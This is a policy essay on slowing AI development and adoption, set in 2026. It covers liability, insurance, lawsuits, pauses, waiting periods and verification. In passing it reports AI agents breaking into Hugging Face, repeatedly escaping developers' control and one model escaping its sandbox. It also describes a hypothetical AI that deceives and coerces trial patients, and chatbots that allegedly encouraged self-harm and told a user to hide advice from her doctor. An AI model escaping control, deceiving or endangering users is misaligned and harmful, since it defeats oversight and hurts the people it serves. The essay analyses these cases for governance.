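The firm will also skip tests that are worth doing. Suppose six more months of testing would halve the chance of disaster and cost the firm $20 million in lost sales. The tests would save society $50 million on average but save the firm only $5 million. The firm has even less reason to add a safeguard that would cut the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion, because it would go bankrupt and lose the same amount either way. Weil makes this point in Noema and concludes that ordinary damages can't control such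 risks.

The largest developers could pay far more than $10 billion, so the shortfall is widest for small firms with dangerous products. For example, investors once valued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, at $2.5 billion. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*.

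The company has since agreed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license its technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together these deals would cover about five months of its recent losses. Families who are still suing may have to share what is left with other creditors. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive blamed regulation and operating problems as well as lawsuits. If a judge approves the sale, the chatbots will keep running under a new owner despite the bankruptcy.

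### Compulsory insurance

One proposed fix is to make developers buy insurance before they release a dangerous model. Weil would have the required coverage rise with the model's potentially dangerous abilities. A developer could release the model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up the money instead.

In the worked example, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $100 million, so the firm would not release the model for a gain of $50 million. Even partial cover above $40 billion would stop this release, because the firm's own $10 billion is also at stake. The premium also falls due before any harm occurs, which makes compulsory insurance more like a firebreak than liability alone is. Weil concedes that compulsory insurance is partly regulation. The law would have to specify which models need cover and how much, so someone would be influencing the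 pace after all.

Insurers have limited assets too, and AI is hard for them to cover when many customers depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI fault. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average. If the faults are independent, $20 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99% of years. If all the customers rely on one model, with a 1% chance a year of a failure that affects them all, the average payout is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

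Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for AI of any kind. An exclusion may work as a natural firebreak, because a clinic that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes itself may decide not to use one. But a clinic with few assets may use one anyway, and an injured patient could then go uncompensated. Verisk's exclusions are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many policies contain them.

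In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear plant operators to buy insurance but capped their liability, so the public bore the risk of damage above the cap. Weil thinks such a cap may be tolerable for nuclear plants, because engineers know how to make them safe, but not for frontier AI, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

### Damages for near misses

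Weil would also have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small accident shows that a catastrophe could have happened. In his example, an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial deceives and coerces them, and 100 people suffer $100,000 of harm each. Compensation comes to $10 million. If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each patient would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

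This works only if near misses are common enough. In the worked example, liability leaves $90 million of expected harm that the firm doesn't count. If the release also had a 10% chance of causing a near miss, a penalty of $900 million would make up the difference. If that chance were 0.5%, the penalty would have to be $18 billion, which the firm couldn't pay. For this firm, a near miss has to be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. (By the same reasoning, the $2 billion in Weil's example is the right sum only if the deployment was almost certain to cause a near miss.)

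Weil acknowledges that the method fails if near misses are unlikely. In a discussion on LessWrong, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. For instance, a developer could train the recruiting system to avoid the kinds of deception that people notice without removing its tendency to deceive.

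American law is a further obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. One objection is that juries can't estimate a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate earlier, before they have seen how the system fails. His reply is fair, but a jury can't revise its estimate later as a regulator can, and its award may run to billions of dollars.

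### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to be in national law on 9 December 2026. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), it treats software, including cloud services, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm, the kind of harm many chatbot users allege.

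The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December, though Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Since developers change AI models often, the directive could cover most models fairly soon. Only individuals can claim, not companies that lose money because of a faulty model. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This may cover some open-weight models, although a company that builds one into a product for sale may still be liable.

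National parliaments have been slow to implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Mondaq reports that only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission proposed similar rules for software in October and expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

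In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job, that person has usually suffered no injury or property damage, so the product directive doesn't help. They have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, and may find it hard to show how the system reached its decision.

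### Lawsuits over chatbots

No American court appears to have decided after a trial whether a developer must pay when its chatbot encourages self-harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her main claims proceed. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, settled her case and several others in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability.

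The settlements left the law unclear. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge found the chatbot to be a product for the purposes of the claims. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question of whether it was a product stayed open. The classification matters because OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, and traditional product liability doesn't apply to services.

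OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a San Francisco court is handling twelve of them together, and five of the eight described in the request to combine them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling was procedural, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the case could continue alongside a similar one in a state court.

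A more recent suit shows how hard it can be to prove causation. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan for stopping it and told her not to mention the plan to a doctor. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also kill people who take their medication, so her parents will have to show both that she would have kept taking the drug without the chatbot's advice and that taking it would have saved her. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI withdrew the model she used from its consumer app the day after she died, before any court had ruled on it.

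A single award rarely matters to a large company. The $6 million that a California jury awarded against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 is less than an hour of Meta's profit, based on the daily profit figure in The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. Thousands of similar claims together can matter, and Meta's later settlement with 48 states could cost it up to $17 billion. But the settlement came 22 years after Facebook's launch. If AI companies expect a similar delay, they will give future payments little weight.

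Character.AI reacted faster. In November 2025, while the families' lawsuits were still pending, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and legislators were also pressing it, so the lawsuits alone don't explain the change. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the prospect of liability can lead a company to restrict a use of AI before any court orders it to.

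### California's case against OpenAI

States can sue without waiting for an injured person to come forward. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want to restrict the company's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. If the court agreed, it would set the pace of this research much as a regulator might.

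California filed its own suit on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of OpenAI's testing. It also alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers many people. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

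California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of those as one violation, each defendant would owe around $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

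Public nuisance law could make liability a better firebreak, since a court can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before the worst harm occurs. But California's case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, so a victory would have little direct effect on how quickly schools or insurers adopt them.

The case also illustrates Ramakrishnan's main worry, that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had looked less carefully would have given the state less evidence. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report incidents, as California and New York do for frontier developers, but they can hardly require a company to report a danger it never looked for. Ramakrishnan therefore wants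 regulators or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating risks properly.

### Harms that courts can and cannot reach

Liability has an advantage over the sector rules that general assistants escape, because a court hearing a negligence claim can start from what happened to a patient without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a medical device. Ramakrishnan considers this flexibility well suited to models that do many things and keep changing. A statute that lists uses in advance can miss important ones, as the first draft of the EU's AI Act did.

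But liability prevents harm only if companies expect to pay for it. At present they can't be sure whether a chatbot is legally a product or which standard of care applies. Weil therefore wants legislatures to set the liability rules early instead of leaving them to judges. A statute making developers pay for physical injuries caused by their models would let companies estimate their costs immediately, but it would give up some of the common law's useful flexibility.

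A court also needs a defendant and a traceable cause, which rules out many of the slower harms. For example, Polish doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI software arrived. If the software caused the whole fall and 40 of every 100 patients have an adenoma, the doctors would have missed about 12 of those 40 before and about 18 afterwards. For each of the 18, the chance that lost skill was to blame is only one in three. Civil courts generally require more than one in two, so all 18 would lose, even though the software had harmed six of them.

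Weil accepts that liability can't deal with political disinformation, or with a developer whose published model leads a rival to take more risks. Liability can't deal with job losses either, because a worker whom AI replaces has usually suffered no legal wrong. Any severance pay the employer owes would be the same if the job had gone to a cheaper supplier.

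## Pauses and speed limits

A pause is a temporary stop, by agreement or by law, to the training, release or use of AI systems. It can start before anyone has suffered and requires no proof of what caused a harm, whereas a court can do little about a harm whose cause nobody can prove, such as a doctor's gradual loss of skill. A speed limit slows the same activities without stopping them. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported slowing down, but most of their proposals concern how fast developers build new models and would do much less to slow adoption by everyone else.

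### What a pause stops

Governments or companies could pause the training of new models, their release, their use in one line of work, or the construction of data centres. A halt to training freezes what models can do, but it doesn't limit how many people use existing models or how much work people hand over to them. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, insurers and schools could still spend ten years building today's models in throughout their work.

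A pause in AI development may even speed up AI's spread. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, suggests enforcing a pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. If a developer now uses 40% of its chips for customers and the rest for training and research, this rule would multiply its capacity to serve customers by 2.5. The developer would then have good reason to cut prices until people used all of that capacity.

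OpenAI's recent history shows how separate training and use can be. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, people were using the company's GPT-6 Astra model so heavily that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI turned those customers away because it was short of computing power, which a training pause frees.

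A training pause could still help institutions respond sooner. If models stopped changing for two years, a regulator such as the FDA could finish reviewing a model before its developer replaced it, and legislators would know what they were regulating. That would shorten *R*, the time until effective limits are in force, but it would not lengthen *D*, the time until a sector depends on the technology.

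A pause in release keeps a new model from the public, but its developer can keep using it. Italy's block on ChatGPT and the American suspension of Fable 5 were pauses like this, and many users switched to other models or got around the block.

### From the 2023 letter to the employees' letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI, which had just released GPT-4, was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so full compliance might have changed little there. The proposed pause covered only the training of more powerful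 systems, so Microsoft could keep building GPT-4 into its search engine and office software.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have had little dangerous behaviour to study. That objection is reasonable if the purpose of a pause is safety research. Schools and regulators could have used a six-month pause in 2023, but only to prepare for models that were already spreading.

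Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause the relevant work if a model failed. The model's developer would notify the others, who would pause similar work too. All of them would study the ability and resume only once their safeguards met a set standard. The scheme could rely on public pressure, contracts between developers, a shared auditor, or law. It would not stop any work while models kept passing, but a developer that expects a failed test to stop its work has a reason to test less thoroughly. An agreement between competitors to hold back products may also break competition law.

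A statement from October 2025 set conditions for ending a pause rather than starting one. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 people who backed the statement.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers made a more modest request. In a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web reported the first-day count of signatories in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter sets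 no trigger, length or penalty for a slowdown because its signatories were asking only for the ability to slow down. That helps explain why so many people with different views signed it.

Few of these proposals are about adoption. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who missed the chance to sign the employees' letter, comes closer because it warns that rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions. But it supports the same slower development as the letter, and those institutions would still have to cope with the models already on sale.

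### The waiting period

The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped turn opinion in the industry towards slowing down. In his September essay, Amodei gave a second reason for slowing down, that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably.

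On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law under which companies would assess a model's risks before using it, even internally, and outside testers could block a model that was too dangerous. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could also stop the training or release of models above certain levels of ability if the safeguards were inadequate. The most specific part of the proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one.

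Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) first describes this as postponing the model's release and later as delaying its training. The release will probably be delayed too, but in the meantime Anthropic can sell its current models to any number of people.

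The wait gains less time than Amodei hoped. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay with the shorter wait but only 2.1 with the longer one, so a one-year delay would probably take a wait of six months or more. Nobody can yet test the forecasting model behind these figures, but the explanation for the small effect is persuasive.

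The AI Futures Project would require a longer gap, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its forecasters like that the public would get each model before it began to speed up research, which would give outsiders time to react. Neither rule delays sales, though, and a developer that can't yet use its new model for research may be more eager to earn money from it.

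Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They would cap how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the cap as safety methods improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the cap.

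### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan, explains how it would work.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of AI chips, which is possible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power use of data centres, which the forecasters estimate would find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go to data centres open to inspectors from both countries. Companies could keep training models there, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two countries would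 raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted people and spend years using models at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

The countries would probably halt all training before they agreed on a ceiling, and the AI Futures Project suggests fitting data centres with equipment that lets them run models but not train them. This is plausible because training a large model requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a small group of chips can answer a user's question by itself. Equipment that restricts traffic between groups of chips would therefore hinder training far more than ordinary use. The distinction is less clear than it used to be, because developers now train models partly on answers that other models produce. A company could generate such answers during the halt and train on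 them afterwards.

Run-only data centres could do nothing except serve customers, so they would be almost the opposite of a firebreak against use. Plan A does restrict the spread of AI in other ways. Buteau says it includes auctioned permits for computing power and robots, and Alexander describes special economic zones that would contain the fastest AI-driven growth. Even so, in the scenario the models can soon do most office jobs. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a public dividend supports the rest. So a plan can delay superintelligence by a decade and still include faster adoption than any country has ever experienced.

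### Limits on one use, on construction and on price

A ban on a single use of AI directly limits adoption. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG reported that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model had told testers where to find knives and talked about sex. OpenAI cut off the toymaker's access to its models. Two months later the California senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill to ban the sale of toys with AI chatbots for four years, to give regulators time to write safety rules. The ban would apply even if a toymaker switched to another company's model.

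This is a firebreak in the full sense, and it imposes little burden, since few families would miss a talking toy they had never owned. But legislators have to think of each use in advance, and a child can talk to much the same character through a tablet app, which isn't covered because it isn't a toy.

Halting the construction of data centres would slow training and use. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, and Singapore approved almost no new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they took so much power and land. A local moratorium does little to slow local adoption, because residents can use models that run abroad. A national one in the United States could raise the price of AI for everyone, as OpenAI's shortage in September suggests. The higher price would apply to harmless and harmful uses alike. The moratorium would take a while to work, because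 companies would finish the buildings they had already started and learn to serve more people with the same chips.

A government could instead tax the use of AI at a rate that rises with the model's ability. The AI Futures Project lists taxes as a possible tool for pacing and public releases as a possible target for rules, but does not develop the combination. Suppose last year's model is untaxed and the newest carries a tax of 30 cents on each dollar of use. A translation agency that finds the new model 10% more useful would stay with the old one, while a drug laboratory that finds it twice as useful would pay the tax. The users who gain most from new abilities would then get them first. Those users are not necessarily the safest, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's model any uniform tax has this flaw. People who ran an open-weight model on their own machines could avoid the tax.

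| Proposal | Trigger | Length | Enforcement | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter: no training beyond GPT-4 | None | At least six months | Developers, then governments | None |
| Coordinated pausing | A failed test | Until safeguards meet a standard | Pressure, contracts, an auditor or law | Little, unless one of them fails |
| Amodei's wait before use in AI research | A new frontier model | 60 to 90 days | Law | None |
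| All computing power to customers | A government order | Temporary | Auditors inside companies | Cheaper and more widely used |
| Plan A | An agreement between the US and China | Until about 2040 | Inspected data centres | Wide use, with some permits and zones |
| California bill on toys | None | Four years | State law | Kept out of toys |
| Halt to data-centre construction | None | Varies | Building permits | Dearer over time |
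| Tax that rises with ability | A model's measured ability | Open-ended | Tax on hosted use | Shifts users to older models |

### Rivals who keep going

Developers have long said that they can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likens the problem to a well-known puzzle in game theory. Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 1, racing while the other slows down at 4, and slowing down while the other races at 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

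The dilemma changes if developers believe that a reckless winner would probably suffer a disaster too. Suppose that belief lowers the value of racing ahead from 4 to 2. Each developer would then prefer to slow down, provided that the other does. They would still need proof of what the other is doing, which evaluators inside each company could supply. When OpenAI explained its training pause, it complained that it had to accept a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

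Evaluators in San Francisco can't supply proof about a developer in Beijing. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks American rules could work for a slowdown, alongside tighter chip export controls, a block on China's use of foreign data centres and better protection against theft. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could use that year and speed up again if it was about to fall behind. Racing might not protect its lead, since a foreign state could steal the models.

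This reply supports a pause of a year at most, which is too short for legislation as slow as the EU's high-risk duties. Only an international agreement could last long enough, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its proposal would give up America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and would hurt industry and financial markets.

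The objection about China is weaker against limits on use. If American hospitals were not yet allowed to let a model prescribe drugs, the country might lose some productivity, but Google could still train a better model than its Chinese rivals.

### Progress stored up for later

A pause may also lead to a larger jump when it ends. Suppose developers double the computing power used for their biggest training run every year. If they stop for three years while factories keep making chips, the first run after the pause could be eight times as large as the last one before it. People would then have to adjust all at once to advances that would otherwise have been spread over three releases.

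Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies this objection to the 2040 plan. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would have huge stocks of chips and a reason to race. How much that matters depends on how high the risk would have been without any agreement. If an unrestrained race would almost certainly have ended in disaster anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if the risk would have been only about 10%, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, the stored chips could make it much higher.

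The AI Futures Project proposes letting each country destroy the other's AI chips, but only by losing its own, so that neither gains by breaking the deal. That deters a deliberate race but adds the danger of a mistaken attack. A ceiling that rises in small steps seems better because it releases the stored progress gradually, though it works only while the agreement lasts. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making the decisions it would require.

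Adoption could make the jump worse. An insurer that had spent three years building a model into its claims department could replace it with a much stronger one in an afternoon, because staff would have no new software to learn and the company would have no databases to connect. Several of the speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would already be gone when the new model arrived. A government that paused training would therefore need its rules on use ready before the pause ended.

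### Who gains and what is lost

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the man calling for a slowdown runs the leading AI company. A pause on training would suit a leader because nobody could overtake it and it could use more of its chips to serve customers. President Trump, by contrast, has written that strong regulation would bankrupt the leaders who want it.

AI companies' finances suggest that they have a stronger reason to resist limits on adoption than limits on training. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October, cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing, about 80% of which it could not cancel. The article treats this as a powerful incentive against any pause. But a company that stops training can still pay for computing by selling the use of its existing models,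 while limits on adoption would reduce those sales. AI companies may well continue to favour limits on training for this reason. That motive doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules.

Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A training pause withholds only the benefits that better models would have added, because doctors and scientists can keep using the ones they have. Banning use takes away benefits that are already available, so it needs better evidence of harm. Alexander adds that other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, continue while people wait for AI that might reduce them, which he thinks is a reason to limit any delay to decades.

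### Checking compliance

Governments can enforce a limit on training more easily than most other limits on AI, because frontier training happens in a small number of very large data centres. The AI Futures Project would put auditors inside each company to see what its chips were doing, and would protect employees who reported cheating. It would also ban companies from buying AI-generated training data, because otherwise they could pay someone else to do part of the forbidden work.

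Some of this has started, with mixed results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says that neither gives them the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that any rule on risk reports could stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. An international agreement would be harder still. Alexander says the work should be finished within a decade or two, partly because inspectors might never find 1.5% of the chips.

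Checking how people use AI is harder than checking how it is trained, because an auditor can watch a few dozen data centres but not every office where someone might use a model to reject a benefits claim. Hosting companies could report some uses, though this would reduce their customers' privacy, and employers could keep records of important decisions. The limits that are easiest to verify therefore apply to training, but the worry about missing firebreaks is mostly about use.

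### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

The US government has not endorsed a general slowdown. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the September calls and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. But the government suspended Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6, so it is willing to stop particular models when officials see a security threat. Otherwise, it has relied on voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

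The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar repeated that demand on the day of Amodei's second essay because he thinks slower development isn't enough. None of these proposals would limit how quickly ordinary employers adopt AI that already exists.

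China's government does not appear to have endorsed a pause either. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before releasing many generative AI services to the public, but its policy is to speed up adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could help to contain a failure, but it does not commit either government to slowing anything down.
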